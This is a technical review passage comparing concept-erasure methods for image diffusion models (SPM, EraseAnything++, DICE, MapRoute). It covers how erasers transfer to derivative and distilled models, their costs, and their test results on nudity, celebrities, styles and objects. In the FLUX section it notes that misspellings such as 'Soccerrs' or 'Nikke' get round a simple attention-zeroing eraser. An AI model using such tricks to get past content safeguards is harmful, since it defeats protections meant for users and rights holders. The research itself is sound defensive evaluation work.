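Mosaic's developers had to train new erasers for FLUX because erasers for Stable Diffusion don't fit it. SPM's proposed library is meant to let people erase concepts from models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without training new erasers.

Reusing an eraser on another model depends on transfer, which means applying its trained weights unchanged. Transfer is easy to confuse with porting, which means training a new eraser by the same method, because both produce a working eraser on a second model. Lyu and colleagues advertise results on seven models, but these appear to be Stable Diffusion 1.4, four models to which they transferred the erasers trained on it, and two for which they trained new ones.

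Later work adds measurements. *GRACE* compares erasers trained separately on three architectures. Ziv and Sharif test erasers on models retrained to generate an image in four steps, and include one direct test of transfer. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods built for Stable Diffusion have trouble on FLUX.

| Erasers | Used on | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
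| SPMs trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5, Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision, Dreamshaper | Transfer | Sample images |
| New SPMs | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL | Porting | Sample images |
| New erasers by six methods | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, FLUX Schnell | Porting | Nudity rates, FID |
| EraseAnything adapters trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX Dev | Four-step versions of both | Transfer | Nudity rates |
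| New erasers by five methods | The same four-step versions | Porting | Nudity rates, image quality |

### Why an eraser might transfer

The argument for transfer has four steps:

1. The derivative model has the same layers and shapes as the base model, so the eraser's vectors fit.
2. Fine-tuning changed the model only slightly, so each layer still represents the target along nearly the same direction.
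3. The regulator therefore still gives a high reading for the target and a low one for everything else.
4. The erasing signal, scaled by that reading, therefore still moves the layer's output to the right place.

Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX all fail at step 1. Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, represents each prompt token with 1,024 numbers instead of 768, so a regulator for $W_K$ has the wrong length. This failure is harmless because the program cannot load the eraser. If a later step fails, the eraser loads normally and only a test can reveal the problem.

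Step 2 depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model. A model fine-tuned for sharper portraits has probably kept its representation of Snoopy, but one retrained to generate images in four steps may have changed much more.

Step 3 can fail even if the old representation stays where it was, because fine-tuning may give the model a new way to draw the target. If an anime model learns to draw cats as girls with cat ears and tails, a regulator trained on ordinary cats may not respond to these images.

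Step 4 may fail when the derivative model draws the target more strongly than the base model does. In the running example, the base model predicts 0.20 for the empty prompt and 0.24 for the target, and the eraser lowers the target prediction from 0.24 to 0.16. If a derivative model predicts 0.32 for the target and the regulator's reading stays the same, the eraser lowers the prediction only to 0.24. This equals the base model's prediction without an eraser, and guidance raises it to 0.50. Doubling the eraser's strength lowers the derivative model's prediction to 0.16, as in the base model.

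SPM's gate adds a different problem because it computes the eraser's strength from the prompt alone. A prompt therefore gets the same strength on every derivative model, even though fine-tuning can change which prompts produce the target. For example, a prompt for a woman by a lake may give a clothed figure in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a nude one in a model trained on erotic images.

### SPM's transfer samples

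Lyu and colleagues trained erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and loaded them into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three of the most downloaded community models, Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper. In their sample images, the targeted concepts disappear and other subjects change little. They also transferred erasers trained to replace one character with another, such as the Joker with Batman, and the samples show the replacement character.

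These samples are strong evidence that an SPM can transfer, but they don't show how often it does. The researchers report no scores for any of the four models, though they scored 800 images per concept for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

A proper test would generate those 800 images on each derivative model three times: without an eraser, with the transferred eraser, and with an eraser trained on that model. Concepts may be harder to erase from a derivative model even with an eraser trained on it, so only the difference between the results of the two erasers measures what is lost by skipping the training.

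Lyu and colleagues also looked for hard cases by training an eraser on the single word "cat" and using it on community models with prompts for elaborate, human-like cats. The cat vanished in some images and became a person in others, often one who still had cat ears.

They suggest that the models associate cat ears with people more than with cats, since both the official model and the community models draw people with cat ears when given the prompt "cat ears". If so, the regulator was never trained to respond to the ears, and they might also remain on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Running the same prompts on the base model would show whether transfer is the cause. The ears are harmless if the eraser is meant to remove cats, but a character's owner might object to a human figure with Mickey's ears.

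The nudity eraser gave mixed results. Lyu and colleagues show it working for eight suggestive prompts on Chilloutmix, a model they describe as optimised towards such content. But they report a failure on community models, where the eraser left the characters unclothed at a strength of 1.0 and worked only when they raised the strength to 2.0 by hand.

This failure shows that a strength of 1.0 is too low. It looks like the failure at step 4, in which a fixed correction is too small for a model that draws the target more strongly. But Lyu and colleagues also list a strength of 2.0 for their nudity tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the failure doesn't establish that the community models need a higher strength than the base model. The gate can't correct the setting, because its formula never gives a strength above 1. Whoever installs a nudity eraser on a model has to choose the multiplier and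 check it there.

### What reuse saves

Transfer is attractive mainly because it saves training time. Lyu and colleagues estimate the GPU-hours needed to erase $c$ concepts from $n$ models and then generate $p$ images with each model:

$$T_{SPM}=1.2c+\frac{(3+0.15c)\,pn}{3600},\qquad T_{ESD}=0.7cn+\frac{3pn}{3600}$$

The first term in each formula is training and the second is image generation. SPM's training term doesn't contain $n$, because the formula assumes that every eraser transfers.

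For 20 concepts, 5 models and 60 prompts, SPM takes 24 hours to train and half an hour to generate 300 images, or 24.5 hours in total. ESD takes 70 hours to train and a quarter of an hour to generate the images, or 70.25 hours. The totals are 40.25 hours for Concept Ablation and 4,100.25 for Selective Amnesia. The paper's claimed speed-up of over 160 times is relative to Selective Amnesia alone. SPM is 2.9 times as fast as ESD and 1.6 times as fast as Concept Ablation.

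On a single model, SPM takes 24 hours to train, compared with 14 for ESD and 8 for Concept Ablation. With two models, SPM takes less training time than ESD, and with three it takes the same time as Concept Ablation. The formula also underestimates the training time for some erasers. The nudity eraser uses five times the usual number of training steps, so it probably takes about 6 hours instead of 1.2.

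The example also assumes very few images. Twenty SPMs double the time per image, from 3 seconds to 6. SPM saves 46 hours (165,600 seconds) of training over ESD, so the extra 3 seconds per image cancel the saving after about 55,000 images. One GPU would produce that many in less than four days.

*GRACE* reports 1.95 seconds per image for SPM and 1.85 for ESD. This difference of about 5% suggests an overhead similar to Lyu and colleagues' own figure of 5% for one eraser.

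Merging avoids the delay for erasers with fixed strengths, but not for gated ones, whose strengths change with every prompt. A program could in principle compute new merged weights for each prompt, because the strengths stay constant while an image forms, but it could not then process different prompts in one batch.

Faster erasure methods also make transfer less useful. *GRACE* lists no training time for SPEED, a closed-form method. SPEED's total for 20 concepts and five models is 4.17 hours, all spent generating 6,000 images. When an operator can edit each model in seconds, reusing an old eraser saves almost no time and is worthwhile mainly if that eraser works better.

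### Training new erasers for other architectures

Lyu and colleagues present their results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL as evidence that SPM generalises to different model structures. They don't explicitly say that they trained new erasers for these models, but the old ones would not have fit. The results are therefore evidence that the method works on other models when erasers are trained for them.

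As with transfer, the evidence consists of sample images. In the SDXL samples, the eraser removes Snoopy but keeps the sea, wheat fields and cyberpunk style from the prompts. The Stable Diffusion 2.1 samples are less informative because that model draws Snoopy and SpongeBob badly even without an eraser, as Lyu and colleagues note.

*GRACE* reports the missing measurements for nudity. Its developers re-estimated the stored directions and retrained the adapters for each model, and compared the result with five other methods. The table gives the percentage of unsafe images, then the FID between the edited and unedited model on 10,000 everyday captions. Lower is better for both.

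| | Unedited | ESD | SPEED | SPM | MACE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 43.8 | 24.3 / 25.68 | 21.4 / 18.70 | 19.1 / 17.82 | 13.2 / 30.71 | 11.1 / 16.57 |
| SDXL | 31.6 | 19.8 / 21.41 | 17.9 / 16.32 | 15.3 / 16.81 | 11.7 / 24.84 | 10.7 / 16.04 |
| FLUX Schnell | 30.0 | 22.9 / 18.73 | 19.6 / 14.84 | 18.3 / 14.51 | 15.5 / 21.62 | 12.6 / 14.93 |

SPM's training method does carry over to other models. It cuts the unsafe rate by 56% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 52% on SDXL and 39% on FLUX Schnell, which still leaves a lot of nudity. Every method in the comparison shows the same decline from model to model. SPM removes more nudity than ESD on all three models and changes other images less.

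Unlike the other two models, FLUX Schnell is a transformer and was trained to generate an image in one to four steps. We cannot tell from the table which of these two differences accounts for its results.

Results for FLUX Schnell also vary between papers. Ziv and Sharif used different prompts and found that ESD cut the share of images with nudity by 24%, from 23.5% to 17.9%, which matches the 24% cut in *GRACE*. But they found that SPEED cut it by only 10%, compared with 35% in *GRACE*. The measured effect of a ported eraser can therefore depend heavily on the prompts, the detector or the settings chosen for the port.

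### What stands in the way on FLUX

Fan and colleagues trace the difficulty on FLUX to its attention layers and text encoder. ESD, UCE and MACE mostly edit cross-attention layers, which FLUX lacks. Fan and colleagues argue that methods applied to FLUX unchanged therefore only partly remove the target.

T5, which supplies FLUX's token embeddings, specialises in whole sentences. To test whether its embeddings capture the similarity of single words, Fan and colleagues compared "nude" with more than 30,000 words in T5's vocabulary. The three closest were "lean", "deer" and "girl", whereas language models prompted for synonyms produced words such as "naked" and "unclothed".

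This would cause trouble for a port of SPM, because Latent Anchoring samples embeddings more often the less similar they are to the target, and similarity measured with T5 would be close to meaningless. Synonyms of "nude" might end up among the anchors, and the anchoring loss would then protect them from erasure. A developer could set $\alpha$ to zero, so that sampling ignores similarity, or choose the anchors by hand. The gate is less of a problem, since it could still use CLIP to compare the prompt with the target.

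T5's output is also about 18 times as large as CLIP's. Fan and colleagues count 256 tokens of 4,096 numbers each for T5, against 77 tokens of 768 for CLIP. Searching this space for prompts that bring back an erased concept therefore takes much more computation.

The simplest eraser for FLUX sets the attention map's columns for the target's tokens to zero. This stops the other text and image tokens from attending to them, and the target disappears. Fan and colleagues show that misspellings easily get around this eraser. "Soccerrs" or "Nikke" produces different tokens, which the eraser misses, so the model still draws football or the Nike logo.

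### How EraseAnything++ erases

Fan and colleagues instead train a LoRA with several losses. To erase the target, they use ESD's loss with velocities in place of noise predictions, and they penalize attention to the target's tokens. They shuffle the words of the training prompts so that the adapter doesn't just learn the target's position in the prompt.

To preserve other concepts, the training loss penalises any change in the model's predictions for unrelated prompts, much as SPM's anchoring loss does. The unrelated concepts come from the language model GPT-4o, because T5 can't identify them.

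A further loss compares attention features. According to the text, it should make the target's features resemble those of unrelated concepts and differ from those of a synonym. The printed formula is

$$L_{rsc}=\log\frac{\sum_i\exp(F^e\cdot F^{k_i}/\tau)}{\exp(F^e\cdot F^{syn}/\tau)}$$

where $F^e$ holds the target's features, $F^{k_i}$ those of an unrelated concept and $F^{syn}$ those of the synonym. With a positive weight, minimising this does the opposite, because the loss falls when the target moves closer to its synonym. Anyone porting the method should check the sign in the published code.

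The main addition in EraseAnything++ is a rule for balancing erasure against preservation. SPM multiplies its anchoring loss by a fixed 1,000. Fan and colleagues adjust the weight during training so that no step does more than a set amount of damage. Let $g_e$ and $g_p$ be the gradients of the erasure and preservation losses. Each update moves the weights against the direction

$$d=g_e+\lambda g_p,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\frac{-g_p\cdot g_e-\varepsilon}{\|g_p\|^2}\right)$$

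where $\varepsilon$ is the damage allowed per unit of step size.

Suppose $g_e=(1,0)$, $g_p=(-0.6,0.8)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Following $g_e$ alone would raise the preservation loss at a rate of 0.6. The formula gives $\lambda=0.5$ and $d=(0.7,0.4)$, which raises the loss at a rate of 0.1, the most that $\varepsilon$ allows. If the two gradients pointed in similar directions, $\lambda$ would be zero and training would follow $g_e$ alone.

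Computing both gradients separately would double the work, so in practice the program tracks the preservation loss from step to step. It raises $\lambda$ when that loss grows faster than allowed and lowers it otherwise.

Fan and colleagues apply the same losses to Open-Sora, a video model. In video, a target erased from the first frame can reappear in a later one, because attention also runs between frames. They therefore apply the full set of image losses to the first frame and extend the penalties to the rest of the clip.

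Results from Ziv and Sharif suggest that the missing cross-attention layers seriously hinder only some older methods. On FLUX Dev, the full-length version of FLUX, a detector found nudity in 25.6% of images before erasure. A newly trained ESD reduced this to 5.7%, and EraseAnything, the FLUX-specific predecessor of EraseAnything++, reduced it to 8.2%. The closed-form methods UCE and SPEED reduced it only to 21.1% and 22.8%.

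So fine-tuning can store the change elsewhere in the model, while closed-form editing loses most of its effect. Ziv and Sharif searched for good settings for the older methods, so moving them to another model with their original settings might work less well.

### Four-step versions of the same model

A fast version of a model is a harder test of transfer than a community model with a new style. Few-step distillation trains a copy of a model (the student) to make a picture in one to four steps that is like the one the original model (the teacher) makes in 28 or 50. The student usually has the same layers as the teacher and starts from its weights, so an eraser made for the teacher can be plugged into the student.

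Ziv and Sharif studied two such pairs. The first is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its public four-step version, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The second is FLUX Dev and a student they made themselves with SCFM, a lighter kind of distillation that trains a rank-64 LoRA. FLUX Schnell is the best-known fast version of FLUX, but Black Forest Labs has not disclosed its teacher.

The researchers first trained new erasers on every model and tested them with 1,000 explicit prompts. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found nudity. DICE is the researchers' own method.

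| | SD 3.5 Large | SD 3.5 Turbo | FLUX Dev | FLUX SCFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 27.8 |
| SPEED | 22.4 | 28.9 | 22.8 | 30.8 |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| DICE | – | 3.2 | – | 5.3 |

The student models generate more nudity than their teachers before erasure, and all four existing methods leave more of it in the students' images than in the teachers'. EraseAnything removes more than two-thirds of the nudity from FLUX Dev but almost none from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

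Even without distillation, an eraser can weaken when the user chooses fewer steps. With EraseAnything on FLUX Dev, the nudity rate rose from 8.2% at 50 steps to 10.0% at 16, although the weights of the model and the eraser were unchanged. Anyone testing a transferred eraser therefore has to use the number of steps that users will choose.

### A measured transfer

Ziv and Sharif then took the EraseAnything adapters trained on the two teachers and loaded them into the students, a procedure they credit to Gandikota and Bau. They compared this with training a new adapter on the student. For FLUX they also tried erasing nudity from the teacher before distilling it.

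The transferred adapters came closest to the teachers' results, but neither student became as safe as its erased teacher. If that ordering holds for both students, the share of images that still contained nudity with the transferred adapter was between 8.2% and 16.3% on FLUX SCFM and between 14.8% and 29.9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

An eraser trained on one model can therefore work better on a new model than an eraser trained there by the same method. This is the best evidence for the second claim, but it comes from a different kind of adapter than SPM. It also falls short of the claim, which requires the eraser to work as well on the derivative model as on the model it was trained on.

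Part of the shortfall arises because the student models generate more nudity than the teacher without an eraser. On FLUX SCFM, an adapter that removed the same share of nudity as on the teacher would leave a nudity rate of 10.5%, which is within the possible range. The comparison covers only nudity rates, not how much the transferred adapters changed other images.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, transferred adapters also had a weak baseline to beat. The new EraseAnything adapter lowered the nudity rate only from 32.3% to 29.9%, so a transferred adapter could do better and still have little effect. FLUX SCFM is an easy case because its speed-up is itself a LoRA, so loading the eraser amounts to adding two adapters to the weights on which both were trained.

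### How far distillation moves a concept

Ziv and Sharif made further measurements relevant to step 2 of the argument, that the model's internal directions hardly move. They added noise to real images and recorded how each model's prediction changed when the prompt was "nudity" instead of empty. This change is the concept's direction in the model's output. They compared each fast model with its full-length counterpart, using FLUX Dev as the reference for FLUX Schnell. They also measured how much a small random change to the weights alters the prediction.

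| Fast model | Cosine similarity of the nudity directions | Length of the direction, relative to the reference | Sensitivity to weight changes, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX SCFM | 0.64 | about 1.4 | 1.07 |
| SD 3.5 Turbo | 0.30 | 1.2 to 3.9 | 2.32 |
| FLUX Schnell | 0.07 | 2 to 5 | 4.37 |

A concept can therefore have a different direction in two models with the same layers. The direction for nudity in FLUX Schnell is nearly perpendicular to the one in FLUX Dev. Schnell may not have been distilled from Dev, so some of that difference could have existed before distillation.

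The transferred adapter did better than the new one on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, even though these numbers would seem to rule out transfer. If the teacher's direction has length 1 and the student's has length 2, with a cosine similarity of 0.30 between them, an eraser that exactly cancels the teacher's direction leaves a remainder of length $\sqrt{4+1-2\cdot2\cdot0.30}\approx1.95$, so it removes almost nothing.

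The calculation is too simple because an adapter changes layers inside the network rather than subtracting a fixed vector from the output, and the student's later layers then process that change with their own weights. The direction was also measured in the final output, while an adapter responds to the inputs of individual layers, which may have moved less than the output did.

Another possible reason is that erasers trained directly on these models start at a disadvantage. ESD's loss, which EraseAnything also uses, steers the model away from the difference between its prompted and unprompted predictions. In models such as Turbo and Schnell, distillation has built guidance into the prompted prediction, which distorts that difference. An adapter trained on the teacher model learned from the undistorted difference.

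Ziv and Sharif found that raising the guidance scale from 1.0 to 3.5 on FLUX Dev made the direction 3.6 times as long. But training the eraser at a scale of 1 raised the nudity rate after erasure from 8.2% to 13.8% on FLUX Dev and from 16.3% to 26.3% on FLUX SCFM.

They also checked whether speeding up a model by distillation and erasing a concept push its weights in opposite directions. Early in SCFM training, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients never exceeded 0.016 in absolute value. Distillation therefore doesn't seem to undo erasure directly, which is consistent with the partial success of transfer.

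### When a new eraser is better

DICE, Ziv and Sharif's method for fast models, keeps ESD's loss and EraseAnything's attention penalty but changes how the noisy training images are made. ESD takes them from the model's own generation process. On a four-step model, most of these images are nearly pure noise, and at that noise level fast models are most fragile and their concept directions most distorted. DICE instead generates a finished image of the target, mixes it with a random amount of noise and trains on the result, so it covers all noise levels evenly.

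DICE also compares the edited model with a frozen copy of the same fast model. Ordinary training for these models instead compares the prediction with the straight line from noise to image. A distilled model no longer follows that line exactly, so the ordinary loss would change its weights even before any erasure.

Both changes help. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, going back to the ordinary preservation loss raised the nudity rate from 3.2% to 12.5%. Going back to the model's own noisy images lowered the nudity rate slightly, to 2.7%, but also reduced image quality from 0.283 to 0.265 on HPSv2, the score based on human preferences. The unedited model scores 0.287.

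On both students, DICE left less nudity than EraseAnything left on the teachers, and therefore less than the transferred adapters did. Training DICE takes about five minutes per concept on an H100 GPU, so 20 new erasers for each of five models would take a little over eight hours. Lyu and colleagues need 24 hours to train 20 SPMs once, on an older A100. For anyone who can run the training, a new eraser designed for the model is faster to train and more thorough than an old one.

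Transferring an eraser still has an advantage for people who have only the eraser file and cannot train a new one. They need an eraser made for a model with the same layers. For FLUX Schnell, the most suitable source model would be its teacher, the model it was distilled from, but nobody outside the company that made it can identify that model.

### Erasers in the text encoder

An eraser that acts only on the text avoids much of this difficulty. MapRoute's mappers, for example, change only the prompt's embedding. If a derivative model keeps the base model's text encoder, a mapper receives the same input as it would on the base model and gives the same output. If the surrogate for "truck" is "cat", the derivative model receives the embedding for a cat and draws one in its own style.

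A text eraser works on a derivative model only if two conditions hold. First, fine-tuning must not have changed the text encoder, as some methods do. Second, the derivative model must not draw the target when given the surrogate. A model that tends to draw nude figures for harmless prompts fails the second condition, because those prompts contain nothing for the eraser to replace.

The number of text encoders matters when moving an eraser to a different architecture. SDXL has two, so an eraser placed after one leaves the target's name intact in the other. FLUX gets its detailed information about each token from T5, so an eraser for CLIP alone would miss it.

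### Converting an eraser

A third possibility lies between transfer and porting: computing new vectors from the old ones. Suppose the inputs to a layer in the two models are related by an invertible matrix $R$, so that an input $x$ in the base model corresponds to $Rx$ in the other. A converted regulator should give the same reading as before, so

$$v_{reg}'=(R^{-1})^Tv_{reg}$$

In the two-dimensional example, the regulator's reading fell from 1 to 0.8 when the target's input changed from $(2,1)$ to $(1,2)$. If fine-tuning caused this change by swapping the two coordinates, the formula also swaps the regulator's coordinates, from $(0.4,0.2)$ to $(0.2,0.4)$, which returns the reading to 1. The erasing signal needs a similar correction for the layer's outputs.

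To estimate $R$, a developer could run the same prompts and starting noise through both models and fit a matrix to the recorded inputs. This needs no erasing loss, and the result could be reused for every eraser in the library, so the work wouldn't grow with the number of concepts. The method requires the relation between the models to be close to linear and each layer to have a counterpart. A base model and a derivative automatically have matching layers, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX don't, because FLUX has no equivalent of the U-Net's cross-attention layers.

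## What the tests show for objects, people, styles, nudity and memorised images

Combining an eraser with others, switching it on per prompt or reusing it on another model is worthwhile only if the eraser removes its target. In tests of SPM, the target still appeared in anywhere from 3% to 95% of images, depending on the kind of target and who ran the test.

### Everyday objects

SPM's worst result comes from MapRoute's test on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. For each eraser, Li, Liang and colleagues generated 200 images of the erased class, 200 for each of three synonyms and 200 for each of the nine other classes. The table averages CLIP's accuracy over the ten erasers.

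| | Erased class, % (lower is better) | Synonyms, % (lower is better) | Other classes, % (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.63 | 83.64 | 98.63 |
| SPM | 95.00 | 83.36 | 99.53 |
| ESD-x | 26.93 | 31.61 | 97.32 |
| ESD-u | 18.27 | 16.26 | 86.76 |
| "RECE" | 21.55 | 22.92 | 98.32 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 23.18 | 98.45 |
| MACE | 8.49 | 10.53 | 97.35 |
| MapRoute | 0.50 | 0.92 | 99.53 |

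SPM preserved the other classes exactly as well as MapRoute did, but it barely erased its targets. The row labelled "RECE" is ambiguous, because RECE and Receler are separate methods and the paper cites Receler for it.

Li, Liang and colleagues don't say which of these figures they measured and which they copied, but the decimals strongly suggest that they measured SPM's scores and copied those of MACE, ESD, UCE and the unedited model. With 200 images, an accuracy can only be a multiple of 0.5%. SPM's scores on erased airplanes, automobiles and birds (97.50%, 99.50% and 91.00%) all fit. Its scores on synonyms fit 600 images (97.67% is 586 of them), and its scores on other classes fit 1,800. MACE's 9.06% on airplanes would be 18.12 images out of 200, and the scores of ESD, UCE and the unedited model don't fit either.

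So the team probably ran SPM themselves and copied most of the other rows, perhaps from the MACE paper, whose protocol they follow. Copying would also explain an odd entry for ESD-x. Its printed accuracy on erased airplanes is 91.11%, but the harmonic mean beside it is correct only if the accuracy is 33.11%, so somebody probably mistyped two digits.

If the rows come from different runs, small differences between them mean little. For example, SPM scores higher on erased airplanes than the unedited model does (97.50% against 96.06%), but this doesn't show that the eraser made airplanes easier to recognise. The gap between SPM and MACE is far too large to be explained by differences between runs.

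### Why SPM did so badly on objects

The measure partly explains this result. CLIP also matched most Snoopy and Mickey images to the target in Lyu and colleagues' own tests, and it labels images coarsely, since an airplane with the wrong wings is still more like an airplane than a frog. But the other methods did much better on the same measure.

The two teams also generated their images differently. Lyu and colleagues used 80 prompt templates and 30 denoising steps. Except in the nudity tests, they also added a negative prompt listing faults such as "watermark" and "low quality". This replaces the empty prompt in guidance and steers the model away from those faults. Li, Liang and colleagues used 50 steps and may have used no negative prompt. Such differences can shift a score by a few points, but they seem too small to make an erased airplane reappear.

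Gate strength could explain the results for synonyms. For a prompt such as "aircraft", SPM's gate depends on CLIP similarity alone and opens only partly. When the prompt names the class, the gate should open fully, so gate strength can explain the 95% result only if the program computed lower strengths than the formula gives. The puzzling scores in Lyu and colleagues' test on Mickey are another reason to suspect that it did.

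The choice of surrogate looks like a more promising explanation. Lyu and colleagues use the empty prompt in nearly all their experiments, but Li, Liang and colleagues say that SPM needs a hand-picked surrogate for each target, and that people often choose one close to the target. If Li, Liang and colleagues trained SPM to turn "airplane" into something like "aircraft", the eraser could have worked perfectly and CLIP would still have found airplanes. This is a guess, but anyone with the training settings could check it quickly.

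MapRoute's near-perfect score also calls for some caution. Li, Liang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to expand each class into ten related terms, such as "kitten" and "siamese" for "cat", and treated them together as the target. If the mappers trained on these terms, their training may have included some of the test synonyms, which would make the test easier than it is for an eraser trained on a single word.

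### People

The same team's test on celebrities gives nearly the opposite result. For each erased person, they generated 250 images from five templates, plus 2,500 images of 100 other celebrities. The first number in the table is the percentage of images in which a face classifier recognised the erased person, and the second is the corresponding percentage for the other celebrities.

| Erased | Adam Driver | Adriana Lima | 50 celebrities |
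|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 93.20 / 91.12 | 83.60 / 91.12 | 92.64 / 91.22 |
| SPM | 2.80 / 81.36 | 3.20 / 80.95 | – |
| MACE | 0.80 / 88.56 | 0.00 / 89.20 | 9.50 / 81.83 |
| GLoCE | 0.00 / 79.40 | 81.60 / 91.16 | 3.20 / 79.28 |
| MapRoute | 0.00 / 91.16 | 0.00 / 91.44 | 0.00 / 90.16 |

SPM removed both people almost completely, but scores for everyone else fell by about ten points. So Li, Liang and colleagues had a working copy of SPM, and the problem on CIFAR-10 was probably specific to objects.

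Both results would be consistent with a hand-picked surrogate. Replacing Adam Driver with another man makes him unrecognisable, but an airplane replaced with an aircraft is still recognisable. The measures also favour people, because a slightly altered face can be enough to defeat a face classifier. SPM may therefore look better on people partly because the task is easier.

GLoCE almost completely failed to erase Adriana Lima, perhaps because its gate's threshold was too high. The threshold may also have been too high for camellias in the test by Shi and colleagues.

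The figures for MACE with 50 celebrities are unreliable as a comparison because they are identical to those Lee and colleagues published for a different test, which used prompts with two people in each image. There is no SPM result for 50 celebrities, so we don't know whether SPM's ten-point loss would grow with the number of celebrities.

### Objects and styles in one prompt

Li, Liang and colleagues ran a mixed test that targeted dogs, trucks, deer and Van Gogh's style, using 50 images for each of 30 object-artist pairings. SPM left most of the objects it was meant to erase recognisable, and it also degraded the objects it should have kept.

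| | Kept objects recognised, % (higher is better) | CLIP score, Van Gogh's style (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.74 | 30.88 |
| SPM | 81.04 | 24.91 |
| MACE | 83.48 | 21.15 |
| MapRoute | 98.37 | 23.83 |

SPM lost nearly ten points on kept objects in this test, but none in the single-object test. MapRoute scored higher than the unedited model, perhaps because a dog is easier to recognise without Van Gogh's brushwork.

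The team probably erased one object at a time, perhaps together with Van Gogh's style, although the test appears to run four erasers together. Erasing three objects at once would leave seven, giving 7 × 3 × 50 = 1,050 images of kept objects, but none of the four percentages is possible with that total. All four fit 1,350 images, the number for nine kept objects. The test therefore provides little evidence about longer lists.

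### Artists' styles

Lyu and colleagues tested style erasure on five artists: Van Gogh, Picasso, Rembrandt, Andy Warhol and Caravaggio. They took 20 prompts per artist from the ESD paper and generated 20 images for each prompt. They erased Van Gogh, Picasso and Rembrandt in turn. In each cell of the table, the first number is the CLIP score for the erased style and the second is the FID averaged over the other four artists. Lower is better for both.

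| Erased style | Van Gogh | Picasso | Rembrandt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 74.01 / – | 70.16 / – | 71.57 / – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 54.60 / 101.0 | 58.11 / 99.6 | 42.41 / 99.2 |
| ESD | 50.64 / 100.8 | 57.45 / 97.0 | 34.48 / 94.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 54.60 / 94.0 | 55.45 / 107.8 | 53.53 / 92.8 |
| Selective Amnesia | 60.84 / 131.6 | 64.58 / 145.0 | 57.54 / 127.0 |
| SPM | 51.80 / 53.6 | 49.22 / 55.5 | 32.69 / 52.1 |

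SPM compares best with other methods on artistic styles. It erased Picasso and Rembrandt more thoroughly than any other method and came close to ESD on Van Gogh, while changing the other artists about half as much. When Van Gogh was erased, for example, the FID for Picasso was 35.39 with SPM and 94.88 with ESD. However, ESD erased characters much more thoroughly than SPM did.

The doubled strength that Lyu and colleagues recommend for styles probably explains some of this improvement. They say it erases styles better without harming other concepts, but they give no scores at the ordinary strength for comparison. The CLIP scores suggest that the other artists remain recognisable. When SPM erased Rembrandt, the score for Caravaggio, whose dark paintings resemble Rembrandt's, fell only from 74.05 to 70.31, compared with 57.60 under ESD.

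Li, Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with three less famous artists. SPM lowered the CLIP score for Brent Heighton's style from 28.46 to 20.39, for Brett Weston's from 25.47 to 19.40 and for Brett Whiteley's from 25.18 to 19.76. The average score for 100 other artists fell from 26.18 to about 25. MACE lowered the target scores further, to between 15.84 and 19.08, but it also lowered the other artists' average to about 22.8. MapRoute erased all three styles more thoroughly than SPM and left the other artists' scores almost unchanged. The team was promoting a rival method, so its results are useful support for SPM's ability to erase styles.

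### Nudity

To test nudity erasure, Lyu and colleagues used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, though the prompts often contain no explicit words. They trained one SPM on the word "nudity" and counted exposed body parts with the NudeNet detector. The eraser cut the count by 85.3%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered explicit images out of the training data, produced less than 30% fewer exposed body parts than Stable Diffusion 1.4.

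That figure already reflects the longer training and doubled strength that Lyu and colleagues use for nudity. They write that SPM still does not meet their expectations for a safe image service, and they suggest combining erasers with other safeguards.

A count of body parts is also hard to translate into a risk for users, because one image can contain several exposed parts. An 85.3% drop in the count doesn't necessarily mean that 85.3% of explicit images became harmless. *GRACE* trained new SPMs for three other models and counted unsafe images, which fell by only 39% to 56%.

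Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* that the I2P prompts are a weak test, because only 2.8% of I2P images had a NudeNet probability above 50% when the dataset's creators examined them. If the same share holds for Lyu and colleagues' images, about 130 of the 4,703 account for most of the result.

Moon and colleagues therefore had a language model write more explicit and violent prompts. The Q16 classifier, which detects inappropriate content in general, flagged 64.7% of the unedited model's images on these prompts and 33.9% on I2P. With Receler, it flagged 27.2% and 17.3%. A model that looks fairly safe on I2P can produce more unsafe images when users ask for them directly, though Receler reduced the flagged share by a larger proportion on the new prompts.

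Newer gated adapters do better on I2P. For the dataset's sexual content, *Gaussian Core LoRA* reports that Q16 flagged 55.0% of images from the unedited model, 3.0% with MACE and none with its own method. The method was less effective on shocking content, where the flagged share fell from 41.8% to 7.8%, and on violence, where it fell from 39.5% to 5.5%.

### Memorised pictures

SPM works well on memorised pictures, the narrowest kind of target. The table gives SSCD copy-detection scores for the two paintings that Lyu and colleagues erased and for works they meant to keep, with one eraser running at a time. A score near 1 means the image is almost identical to the original model's.

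| Prompt | *The Great Wave* erased | *The Starry Night* erased |
|---|---|---|
| The erased painting | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Two other works by the same artist | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.87, 0.84 |
| Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Monet's *Water Lilies* | 0.91 | 0.94 |

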